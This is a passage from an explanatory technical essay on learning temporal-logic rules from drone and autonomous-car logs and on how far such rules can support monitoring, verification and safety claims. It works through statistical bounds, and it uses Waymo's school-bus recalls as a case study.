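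For short rules, fixed wording may be better than fluent prose. A simple program could translate the yaw rule as "at every recorded step where the yaw changes, the roll changes at that same step", and the glide rule as "if the drone glides at any recorded step, it glides at every recorded step". These sentences are a little stiff, but they exclude both misreadings described earlier.

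## What engineers can check with a learned rule

An engineer who has read a learned rule correctly can use it for four kinds of check. The engineer compares different things in each, so a pass or a failure means something different.

| Check | What the engineer compares | Meaning of a pass | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | a new run with the rule | the run resembles the log in this respect | the run does something that no recorded run did |
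| Model checking | all runs of a model with the rule | no run of the model breaks the rule | the model allows a run that breaks the rule |
| Review | the rule with the engineer's expectations | the engineer expected this pattern | the vehicle, the log or the engineer's idea of the vehicle needs another look |
| Regression testing | runs of new software with rules from the old software | the tested runs keep the old pattern | the behaviour has changed, deliberately or not |

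The monitoring row assumes that every recorded run satisfies the rule.

### A monitor for the glide rule

The rule (F glide) → (G glide) becomes a monitor with four states. At each step, the monitor reads whether the drone is gliding and moves to the next state:

| Current state | Next state if the drone glides | Next state if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Gliding so far | Powered so far |
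| Gliding so far | Gliding so far | Mixed |
| Powered so far | Mixed | Powered so far |
| Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

Take an invented flight of five steps in which the drone climbs under power and then glides home:

| Step | Glide | State after the step | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | Powered so far | no violation yet |
| 2 | false | Powered so far | no violation yet |
| 3 | false | Powered so far | no violation yet |
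| 4 | true | Mixed | alarm |
| 5 | true | Mixed | alarm |

The alarm at step 4 is final because no transition leads out of "Mixed", but a pass is final only when the flight ends. The monitor only has to store which of the four states it is in, however long the flight is.

The alarm only means that the flight differs from the flights in the log, so it is the same whether the pilot planned this glide or the engine failed. A flight can also pass and still be unsafe, because a drone that flies under power into a hillside never sets off this alarm.

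Some rules cannot produce an alarm in time to help. G(low battery → F land) requires the drone to land at some point after its battery runs low. While the drone is still in the air, it could land later, so the monitor can report a violation only once the recording has ended. A deadline, such as landing within 120 seconds, fixes this.

Monitors already run on real aircraft, but mostly with rules that people wrote. Baumeister and colleagues integrated their monitors into Volocopter's electric aircraft, and had to develop them to strict aeronautical standards because the aircraft's safety depends on them. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* describes specifications that engineers used both to search log files after flights and to monitor a flight computer on a test rig. Schirmer (2026) shows how to translate aviation safety documents into monitors. An alarm from such a monitor means that the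 aircraft has violated a requirement, which is a much better reason to intervene than a change from its usual behavior.

Alarms based on a robot's usual behavior can still be useful. In *Reducing Failure Rates of Robotic Systems though Inferred Invariants Monitoring* (2013), Jiang, Elbaum and Detweiler automatically inferred conditions from the messages passed between parts of a robot's software and turned them into monitors. They tested the monitors on a drone that had to land on a moving platform, and reported significantly fewer failures.

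### Checking a model instead of a run

A monitor checks one flight at a time, while model checking covers every flight that a model of the vehicle allows, including flights nobody has recorded. The model is a set of states with the possible transitions between them. In outline, the checker pairs each state of the model with a state of the monitor and explores all the pairs it can reach. If it reaches a pair in which the rule is broken, it returns the path to that pair as a counterexample.

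Suppose a model of the drone has three modes, climb, cruise and descend, which follow one another in that order and all use the engine. The checker can reach only three pairs, each with the monitor state "Powered so far". It never reaches "Mixed", so it has proved the glide rule for every run of the model, however long.

We can add a fourth mode, "engine out", in which the drone glides after its engine fails during the cruise. The checker then reaches "engine out" together with "Mixed" and returns the counterexample climb, cruise, engine out. The first proof was correct, but it covered only a drone whose engine never fails. A proof applies to the real vehicle only if the model includes everything the vehicle can do that affects the rule's features.

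A model can also allow manoeuvres that the drone could never perform. If the counterexample contains one, the engineer has to correct the model. If the drone could perform the manoeuvre, the learned rule may have been a coincidence of the log, or the design may have a fault. Engineers should not build the model from the log that produced the rule, because a manoeuvre missing from the log would then be missing from the model too.

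Xu (2020), in *Robust Inference and Verification of Temporal Logic Classifier-in-the-loop Systems*, spells out such conditions for a vehicle that uses learned formulas to choose its actions. One formula might tell a car to accelerate if the light is green and the car ahead has been moving away for two seconds. The planned guarantee applies only if all of the following hold:

- The vehicle obeys a known linear equation of motion.
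- It starts within a fixed distance of the starting point of some human demonstration.
- Its surroundings stay within a fixed distance of those in that demonstration.

Xu sets out the verification problem but reports no experiments. The third condition is the hardest to guarantee on a public road, where other drivers don't have to behave as they did in the demonstrations.

### Review, new versions and circularity

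An engineer reviews a learned rule by reading it and deciding whether it makes sense. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives an example based on a fraud in Kentucky, where voters left the booth before confirming their votes and corrupt officials went in and changed them. The team's tool learned the rule G(official in booth → enter password) from labelled runs of a model of the voting machine. The rule allows an official in the booth only at the password stage, a requirement that experts had so far left implicit. A surprising rule can be just as valuable. One led Jin and colleagues to a bug in a diesel-engine controller.

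For regression testing, an engineer mines rules from flights with the old software and uses them to monitor flights with the new software. If the yaw rule, G(yaw change → roll change), held before and fails now, the drone has started to turn without banking. The developers may have intended this, or it may be a side effect of another change. Both sets of flights should have similar routes and wind, because differences in either could also explain the failure. Zhang and colleagues name regression testing as a use for learned rules, but their experiments do not include it.

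When engineers test a vehicle against rules mined from its own behaviour, its faults can become part of the standard. Suppose a bug switches off a drone's position lights whenever the battery is low. Every recorded flight then satisfies G(low battery → ¬lights on), and a miner may return this as a rule. A test against that rule would pass the faulty drone and flag a repaired one.

Having people review the rules first may not catch every problem. Most engineers would probably question a rule that turns off the lights, but reviewers can only question the rules that the miner returns. In the capture-the-flag experiments, people also approved many specifications that they should have rejected.

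Comparing versions also avoids the objection, because it doesn't assume that the old version was right. The old rules only record what the drone used to do, and an alarm shows the engineer where to look. In the example, the alarm would point the engineer to the repaired lights, and the engineer could then delete the rule. The comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

Filtering the log by some outside standard before mining also helps. *Adversarial Specification Mining* (Kang and Lo, 2020) does this for Java programs. It cuts a trace off where a method call raises an error, and discards all the traces of a test that seems to have left a file or network connection open. For a drone, an engineer could remove flights with hard landings or near misses. Such filtering catches only the faults that somebody thought to look for, which would probably not include the lights.

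The objection weakens a pass much more than an alarm, because a vehicle could pass by repeating an old mistake. An alarm is still evidence that the vehicle has departed from its old behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was correct.

### Rules that the log never put to the test

Suppose the battery never runs low in a log of 200 flights. All 200 flights satisfy G(low battery → F land), but they also satisfy G(low battery → G ¬land), which means that once the battery is low, the drone never lands. Both rules are vacuously true. An engineer who sees only the first could easily conclude that the drone has a working emergency procedure.

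The simplest protection is to count how often the log tested the rule. Kang and Lo describe two measures:

- Support is the number of occasions on which the log could have broken the rule but did not.
- Confidence is the support divided by the number of occasions on which the log could have broken the rule. If there were none, confidence is 1 by definition.

Confidence alone is therefore misleading. A rule that was never tested has a confidence of 1, higher than the 0.95 of a landing rule that held on 38 of 40 occasions. Kang and Lo require a confidence of 1 and a support of at least 1, which excludes rules that were never tested. For vehicles, it makes sense to count separate events instead of time steps, because one minute of low battery in a log with 50 readings per second is 3,000 steps but only one emergency.

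Engineers can also replace the right side of the rule with "false" and test the result on the log. G(low battery → false) means the same as G ¬low battery, "the battery is never low". If this is true of every flight, the original rule is true regardless of the part about landing. The same check works for the glide rule, where (F glide) → false means that the drone never glides.

A search for the tightest rule gives some protection against rules that hold only because their trigger never occurs. In the log of 200 flights, the landing rule G(low battery → F land), of size five, can never be a tightest rule, because G ¬low battery, of size three, also fits the log and is strictly tighter. A miner that only fills in a template such as G(a → F b) lacks this protection, as does an engineer who writes the rule by hand and checks it against the log.

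### Generating tests that try to break a rule

A rule can have plenty of support in the log and still be false in situations the log does not cover. Engineers can challenge a rule in several ways, but the studies below did not try them on real vehicles. The closest tests used a simulated robot arm and a taxi in a grid world.

Kang and Lo's tool, DICE, attacks rules about the order in which a program calls its methods. It works in three steps:

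1. It takes six templates with two events each, such as "a is always followed by b at some later point", and keeps every rule that fits the recorded traces.
2. For each rule, it searches for a test that breaks it. The search changes and recombines the most promising tests over many generations. A test scores 0 if it breaks the rule, 0.33 if it supports the rule, 0.66 if it only contains one or both of the events, and 1 if it contains neither. Lower is better.
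3. It discards the broken rules, and uses the remaining rules and the new traces to learn an automaton.

Tests that support a rule score higher because a small change to one may break the rule. For the yaw rule, a similar search would score flights with banked turns higher than straight flights, then vary the turns until the drone yawed without rolling.

Kang and Lo gave DICE every possible rule from the templates for three Java classes, for which human experts had already marked the true rules. On average, 621.7 of the rules for each class were false, and DICE disproved 580 of them, or over 93 per cent. The test generator that DICE is based on failed to disprove more than four times as many false rules as DICE did. On 11 Java classes, the automata from DICE had an average F-measure, which combines precision and recall, of 87.8 out of 100, compared with 68.4 for the best earlier tool.

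Even so, a rule that survives may well be false. Across the three classes, 125 false rules survived alongside 133 true ones, so nearly half of the surviving rules were wrong. The false share should be lower for rules that already fit a varied log, because this test started with every rule the templates allow.

Moving this method to vehicles would require a simulator, because it needs more tests than anyone could fly. DICE went through about 505 generations in its 15-minute search, or some 25,000 tests at the generator's default of 50 per generation. Jin and colleagues used much the same idea when they searched for simulations that violated their engine requirements.

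DICE also assumes that the program is right, so it deletes any rule that a test breaks without raising an error or leaving something open. An engineer who finds a flight that breaks a rule about a drone should instead first consider whether the drone is at fault.

### Asking for a particular kind of rule

With ATLAS, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, the analyst can constrain the form of the rule's formula before the search and set goals such as "use these features as often as possible". ATLAS passes the constraints and goals to a MaxSAT solver together with the labelled runs.

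In one example, a program has two processes that must never be in a critical section of the code at the same time. From a recorded run, the older learner Flie may return the rule "process 0 begins at its first instruction". This is true of every run, so more runs would not rule it out. The analyst asks ATLAS for a rule of the form G φ, where φ has no temporal operators and refers to the critical sections as many times as possible. ATLAS then returns G ¬(critical₀ ∧ critical₁), which is the property the program must satisfy.

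The team compared ATLAS with Flie and with LTLSketcher, which fills the gaps in a partly written formula. Each tool had three minutes per problem to find one of the expected formulas:

| Problems | ATLAS | Flie | LTLSketcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-process program | 30 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Voting machine | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Simulated robot arm | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
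| Weakening a rule that is too strict | 53 of 78 | 30 of 78 | 11 of 78 |

The comparison favours ATLAS, because the other two tools could not take the full constraints as input. Flie had to list formulas until it produced an expected one. The results show that constraints help people who already know roughly what they want, as safety engineers often do.

The last row could be useful for monitors that give false alarms. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a rule requires a radiation machine to have a protective device in place whenever it is in X-ray mode. The rule is too strict while the machine is changing modes with the beam off. ATLAS used labelled examples to weaken the rule so that it applies only when the beam fires. An engineer could similarly limit the yaw rule to forward flight if the log had a feature for hovering.

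Constraints do not prevent a learned rule from being vacuously true. Zhang and colleagues suggest a constraint that excludes implications with the same formula on both sides, such as p → p, but G(low battery → F land) would satisfy it. An analyst who asks for a rule about low batteries may well get one from a log in which the battery is never low.

### Choosing between candidates with a question

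When several rules fit the log equally well, an engineer can choose between them by judging an example on which they disagree. The two gliding flights discussed earlier fit both g → G g and F g → g, where g stands for "glide". These rules disagree about a flight that starts under power and then glides, so the engineer can eliminate one of them by deciding whether such a flight is acceptable.

Roy and Huang turn this into a learning method. Their program keeps all the formulas up to a certain size that fit the examples so far. It picks the current best formula and a rival, finds a trace that one accepts and the other rejects, and queries a teacher for the label. It then deletes every formula that contradicts the label. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the program drops the rival without querying the teacher. In a known environment, it queries only traces that are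 possible there.

A test of this method used 36 target formulas and a simulated teacher that never made mistakes. When the program compared its formula with every rival, it found a formula equivalent to the target in every run. Including the traces it started with, it needed an average of 16.2 labelled traces when any trace was allowed and 12.5 in the grid worlds. Correct hints about the intended behaviour reduced the number of questions by up to 16 per cent. Wrong hints did little harm if they only changed the order of the rivals, but if they narrowed the search, the success rate fell to between 54 and 74 per cent.

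Random testing was a poor substitute for these questions. A version of the program that compared only three candidate formulas at a time asked fewer questions, but it ended with a wrong formula in 135 grid-world runs. Testing with 60 random runs exposed only three of these errors, and testing with 300 exposed 21. Roy and Huang estimate that the undetected wrong formulas misclassified at most 0.2 per cent of random runs. Sixty ordinary flights without an alarm are therefore weak evidence that a monitor's rule is the right one.

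This method also answers the circularity objection better than the others do, because its labels come from somebody's judgement of what is acceptable rather than from the vehicle's usual behaviour. However, the teacher sees only the features, and a human teacher would sometimes give the wrong label.

### Rules for building a controller

Engineers can also use a specification to build a new controller automatically, which is called synthesis. The controller must satisfy the specification whatever its surroundings do. For LTL in general, the time this takes can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. A restricted form called GR(1), for generalized reactivity of rank 1, is much easier to handle:

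(I₁ ∧ G S₁ ∧ GF J₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘ) → (I₂ ∧ G S₂ ∧ GF K₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Kₙ)

The left side of a GR(1) formula lists assumptions about the surroundings, and the right side lists what the system guarantees when they hold. Each side can have a starting condition (I), a condition that always holds (S), and conditions that keep recurring (J and K). A delivery drone might have the rule GF pad free → GF landed, which means that if the landing pad keeps becoming free, the drone keeps landing. GR(1) formulas describe infinite traces, since on a finite trace GF p would only concern the last step. Synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of features.

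*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) describes GR1Mine, a tool that learns rules stating what a system guarantees when certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. It requires as input which features belong to the surroundings and which the system controls. Every positive trace that satisfies the assumptions must satisfy the guarantees, and every negative trace must satisfy the assumptions and break a guarantee. The condition on negative traces rules out assumptions that never hold, which would make the rule vacuous.

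The team tested GR1Mine on 60 specifications of hardware protocols and 60 from a synthesis competition that were not in GR(1) form. Each tool had three minutes to separate 20 positive from 20 negative traces. A formula is realizable if some controller can satisfy it no matter what its environment does.

| Tool | Hardware protocols solved | Competition problems solved | Realizable formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
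| GR1Mine | 60 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 98 of 98 |
| ATLAS, any LTL formula | 33 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 39 of 51 |
| ATLAS, simple GR(1) form | 22 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 23 of 23 |

One of the unrealizable formulas required that a certain request eventually arrive. It separated the traces correctly, but the controller cannot make somebody else send a request. A drone rule requiring that the wind eventually drop would have the same problem.

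"Solved" here means only that the formula separates the 40 six-step traces. A realizable formula can still be wrong, in which case a controller built from it would reliably do the wrong thing. If the formula was learned from the drone with the faulty lights, the new controller could also switch its lights off.

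## From a few rules to a claim of safe behaviour

Suppose a developer has recorded 10,000 drone flights, and none of them breaks the yaw rule, G(yaw change → roll change), or the glide rule, (F glide) → (G glide). Roy and colleagues never claim that such rules show a drone to be safe. A developer who has to convince a regulator might be tempted to, though, and the argument would need four premises:

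1. The features record the hazards.
2. Future flights will resemble the flights in the log.
3. If no flight in the log breaks a rule, few later flights will break it.
4. A drone that keeps the rules does no harm.

If all four are true, the drone will rarely do harm. Each of them faces a serious objection.

### Hazards that the log misses or gets wrong

Roy and colleagues name no features for buildings, people or other aircraft. Engineers can add such features, but a coarse feature can still hide a near miss, and a feature can also be wrong.

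On 12 January 2026, an empty driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without hitting anyone.

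If a log took the feature "at a bus with active signals" from the assistant's answer, this run would satisfy the rule G(at a bus with active signals → stopped), just as a car that fails to detect a pedestrian can satisfy a rule about braking. The investigators had video of what happened, and the bus had its own cameras.

The developer can reply that this problem is manageable. Engineers can start from a list of hazards, define a feature for each, and compare a sample of runs with an independent source such as the bus cameras. That comparison gives an error rate for the features. A run can break the rule only if the log shows a violation or the log is wrong, so

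P(rule broken) ≤ P(log shows a violation) + P(log is wrong about the rule)

This is a good reply for the hazards on the list. But if the log gives the wrong result for the rule in 1 per cent of runs, this calculation can never bring the limit below 1 per cent, however many clean runs the developer collects.

### A fleet and the school buses

The second premise, that the future will resemble the log, is hardest to defend for rare situations. Waymo's trouble with school buses is a well-documented example.

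On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation the next month. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's fleet had already passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week.

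In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The software has a function that keeps cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, it sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

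Suppose someone had mined the rule G(stop arm out → ¬passing the bus) from Waymo's logs that spring. Waymo says the fault appeared only with the August release, so the rule might have held in every recorded encounter. It would have accurately described software that Waymo was about to replace. A July log would have been even less useful, because most American schools are closed then and the rule would have been vacuously true of nearly every drive.

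Encounters with school buses are also rare relative to the miles driven. In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer cited "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). If that meant 5,000 encounters in two million miles, a car would meet a stopped bus about once every 400 miles, and a log of 10,000 five-mile rides would contain about 125 encounters.

Waymo had installed a fix on all its cars by 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), its letter of 20 November. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, although some of those cars may not have had the fix yet. A year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents it knew of had happened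 after the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another unexpected problem, in which cars might slow but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. According to NHTSA, another recall in 2026 covered software that could let cars enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed.

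The best reply is that the fleet's overall record carried over to new conditions. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars drove 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where the roads and traffic were new to them, with 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The car that drove around the bus was also in Atlanta, but passing a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to a crash count. An average over millions of miles can therefore stay the same while a rule about one rare situation stops being true. Human drivers are also a low standard here. Education Week cites an estimate that they break school-bus laws 42 million times a year, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January.

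A developer can also narrow the premise to flights or drives with the same software, in the same places and at the same time of year. The narrower premise is much more believable, but the claim soon stops applying. Waymo's August release, for example, was in wide use from mid-September, and the company began to replace it on 5 November, about seven weeks later.

### How often an unbroken rule may break

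Suppose that the features are accurate and that future flights come from the same source as the logged ones. The developer still needs to know how often a new flight will break a rule that 10,000 flights have kept. The mining algorithms do not estimate this rate. The guarantees that Neider and Roy list for the various methods, such as "sound" and "minimal", describe the rule's fit to the recorded runs and its size.

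The simplest case is a rule that an engineer wrote down before seeing any of the flights. Let p be the probability that a flight breaks it. If the flights are independent, the probability that N of them all keep the rule is (1 − p)^N. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean log would have been a 1-in-20 stroke of luck:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ (ln 20)/N

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. With 10,000 flights, the bound is therefore 0.03 per cent, or one flight in about 3,300.

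This bound does not apply to the published rules, because the algorithm looked at the flights and chose rules that none of them broke. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, at least one will probably get ten heads. An algorithm that tries an enormous number of formulas can likewise find one that fits the flights by luck.

To correct for this, let H be the number of formulas the search could have returned. Call a formula bad if it fails on more than a fraction ε of all flights.

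1. A particular bad formula survives N independent flights with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN).
2. There are at most H bad formulas, so the probability that any of them survives is at most H × e^(−εN).
3. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

ε = (ln H + ln 20)/N

With 95 per cent confidence, every formula that survived the log fails on at most this share of flights.

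The syntax graph of Neider and Gavran gives a crude value for H. The drone study allowed formulas of size up to 10, so the graph has ten nodes. With the four features that Roy and colleagues name in 2022 and their eight operators, each node has one of 12 labels, which makes 12¹⁰ or about 6.2 × 10¹⁰ combinations. Node 2 has one possible left child, node 3 has two, and so on up to nine for node 10, so there are 9! = 362,880 ways to assign the left children and as many for the right ones. Multiplying these numbers gives

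H ≈ 12¹⁰ × (9!)² ≈ 8 × 10²¹

Shorter formulas are included, since a formula can leave some of the nodes unused. The logarithm of H is about 50.5, so

ε ≈ (50.5 + 3.0)/10,000 ≈ 0.53 per cent

That is one flight in about 190, nearly 18 times the bound for a rule chosen in advance. The increase is surprisingly small for a search over more than a billion trillion formulas.

The count is much too high because it includes the same formula many times, but this barely affects the bound. If the real number were a million times smaller, the bound would fall only to 0.40 per cent. If the study had 12 features instead of four, the bound would rise to 0.59 per cent. The bound also covers all the surviving formulas at once, including both published rules and the size-nine formula that joins them with "and".

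Short rules can have a tighter bound if the developer divides the 5 per cent risk of error beforehand, allowing 0.5 per cent for each size from 1 to 10, instead of applying it all to one big search. For size four, H is 12⁴ × (3!)² = 746,496, and the bound becomes (ln 746,496 + ln 200)/10,000, or about 0.19 per cent. This gives some mathematical support to Ghiorzi and colleagues' appeal to Occam's razor.

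All these numbers depend on N, and N may be much smaller than 10,000:

| Independent flights | Bound for a rule chosen in advance | Bound for a rule from the search |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.53% |
| 3,333 (one of three equal groups) | 0.09% | 1.6% |
| 500 (a small group) | 0.6% | 11% |
| 100 | 3% | 53% |

One reason is that Roy and colleagues learned their rules from three groups of flights, so a rule that describes only one group is supported only by that group's flights. They also used k-means on the same flights to set the group boundaries, and strictly speaking the bound does not hold within a group unless the boundaries come from other data. The developer can avoid both problems if the rule is true of the whole log, as Gaglione and colleagues say the learned formulas were.

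Correlation between flights is probably the bigger problem. Suppose the 10,000 flights came from 100 trained controllers, and each controller either always banks into its turns or sometimes doesn't. A hundred flights by the same controller then provide little more information than a few would. For a claim about the next controller trained, N is closer to 100 than to 10,000. At N = 100 the bound is 53 per cent, which is useless, and with 53 or fewer independent flights the formula gives a bound above 100 per cent.

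The developer can avoid the search penalty by mining the rules from 5,000 flights and testing them on the other 5,000. The second half played no part in choosing the rules, so if none of those flights breaks a particular rule, its bound is (ln 20)/5,000, or 0.06 per cent. Without the split, the bound from the same log was 0.53 per cent, almost nine times higher. Because flights by the same controller are correlated, the developer should put all of a controller's flights in the same half and count controllers rather than flights.

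A low bound per run can also be misleading when the rule's condition seldom arises. If none of the 125 school-bus encounters in 10,000 rides breaks the bus rule, the bound is 0.03 per cent per ride but 2.4 per cent per encounter, and the second figure would matter more to parents at a bus stop.

### How low the rate has to be

If each run is a ten-mile drive, 10,000 runs cover 100,000 miles, and the 0.03 per cent limit from a clean log amounts to about 3,000 violations per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, reports that American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Most violations kill nobody, but a log of this size is far too small to support any claim about deaths.

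Kalra and Paddock apply the same formula to miles instead of runs, and also ask how many miles more demanding comparisons would take. Their results, all at 95 per cent confidence, use the human rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles:

| What the driving should show | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries | Miles for crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
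| The rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 per cent lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 11 billion miles in the last row would give cars that really are 20 per cent better an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 500 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries by test-driving alone.

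Their conclusion needs updating for injuries. When they wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Quartz (2026) reports that by March 2026 Waymo had passed 220 million miles, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes. That mileage exceeds every figure in the table's columns for injuries and crashes. Showing safety on deaths remains difficult. Waymo says its fleet drives over four million miles a week, so it should have passed 275 million miles in the summer of 2026, but the table's first row applies only if nobody died in those miles. Driving eleven billion miles at four million a week would take 53 years.

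Frequent software releases make it even harder. Waymo's August release was in wide use for seven weeks and drove roughly 14 million miles in that time, about a twentieth of the smallest figure for deaths. Pooling miles across releases assumes that each release is at least roughly as safe as the last. That may be true on average, but the August release was worse than its predecessor around school buses.

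### Two drones that keep the same rules

Even a perfectly reliable rule supports a safety claim only if following it prevents harm. Suppose two delivery drones are sent on the same route, north along a street and then left into a side street. Drone A reaches the customer's garden, where its recording ends. Drone B has a faulty position sensor and flies the whole route 20 metres too far north, so it misses the side street and hits an office building. Its recording ends at the same step as Drone A's.

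| Step | Low battery | Glide | Yaw change | Roll change | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | false | false | flies north | flies north |
| 2 | false | false | false | false | flies north | flies north |
| 3 | false | false | true | true | turns into the side street | turns towards the building |
| 4 | false | false | false | false | flies west | flies west |
| 5 | false | false | false | false | reaches the garden | hits the building |

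Both drones follow the two published rules, rolling when they yaw and never gliding. Their traces are identical, so no formula over these four features could distinguish them. Even if drone B flew into a building on each of 10,000 independent flights, the bounds on how often it breaks the two rules would be as low as drone A's.

The developer could fairly reply that nobody should expect two rules to exclude every harm, and that the answer is to add a rule for each hazard. A rule against hitting buildings might be

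G(airborne → d > vr + v²/(2a))

Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, v is the drone's speed, r is its reaction time and a is the deceleration it can achieve. The right side is the drone's stopping distance. At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², this is 2 + 10 = 12 metres. The shorter rule G(d > 0) would also exclude collisions, but a monitor for it would raise the alarm on impact. With the longer rule, the alarm comes when the drone still has just enough room to stop.

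To check this rule, the log would need:

- whether the drone is airborne
- the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, from a laser scanner or another source that does not rely on the drone's position sensor
- the drone's speed
- how hard it can brake with its current load and in the current wind

It would also need the speeds of any moving obstacles. The distance must not come from drone B's own map and position, since these would show a clear street right up to the crash.

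A miner that had these features and a suitable template could perhaps learn the numbers. But from successful flights alone, it would learn how much room the drone usually leaves. Finding out how much room it needs takes physics and braking tests. A person also has to identify buildings as a hazard, and the list of hazards has to be long. For example, a rule about stopped school buses does not protect a child who crosses the road somewhere else. In January 2026, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in California.

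Counting collisions is a more direct way to make a claim about them. If 10,000 independent flights include no collision, the probability of a collision on a similar flight is at most 0.03 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This method requires a reliable record of collisions and future flights like the past ones, but no mined rules and no premise connecting rules to harm. Mined rules add very little if the only aim is to show that a drone rarely crashes.

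### Claims that need fewer premises

The rules are more useful for supporting claims weaker than a claim of safety. For example, a developer needs only accurate features to show that none of 10,000 recorded flights breaks the yaw rule. By also testing the rule on independent held-out flights, the developer can put a limit on how often similar flights will break it. A regulator could check both claims, and these checks could reveal a careless safety argument. One reliably recorded exception, for instance, would refute a developer's claim that the drone always keeps its distance from buildings.

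Finding surprises does not require a complete list of hazards either. An engineer who did not expect the glide rule can ask why no flight mixes powered flight and gliding, and may discover that no simulated situation called for mixing them. A sudden rise in violations is also worth investigating, even if nobody has proved that the earlier software was safe. Waymo's engineers found the fault in the August release while analysing an increase in the number of times its cars passed school buses with the stop arm out.

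Rules can also show where to test next. If the log contains only 125 encounters with school buses, the developer can stage more. Three hundred independent staged encounters without a violation would bring the bound down to about 1 per cent per encounter. In ordinary traffic, at one encounter every 400 miles, the same number would take about 120,000 miles. The staged encounters have to be varied, or they will count as far fewer than 300. In Atlanta the car came from a side street, and in Austin it was travelling towards the bus from the opposite direction. Lighting may matter too. *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, by the safety researcher Philip Koopman, reports that Waymo told an Austin television station it was working with the school district to collect data on different light patterns. The bus rule does not identify which variations matter, but a count of the encounters behind it shows how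 few variations the cars have met.
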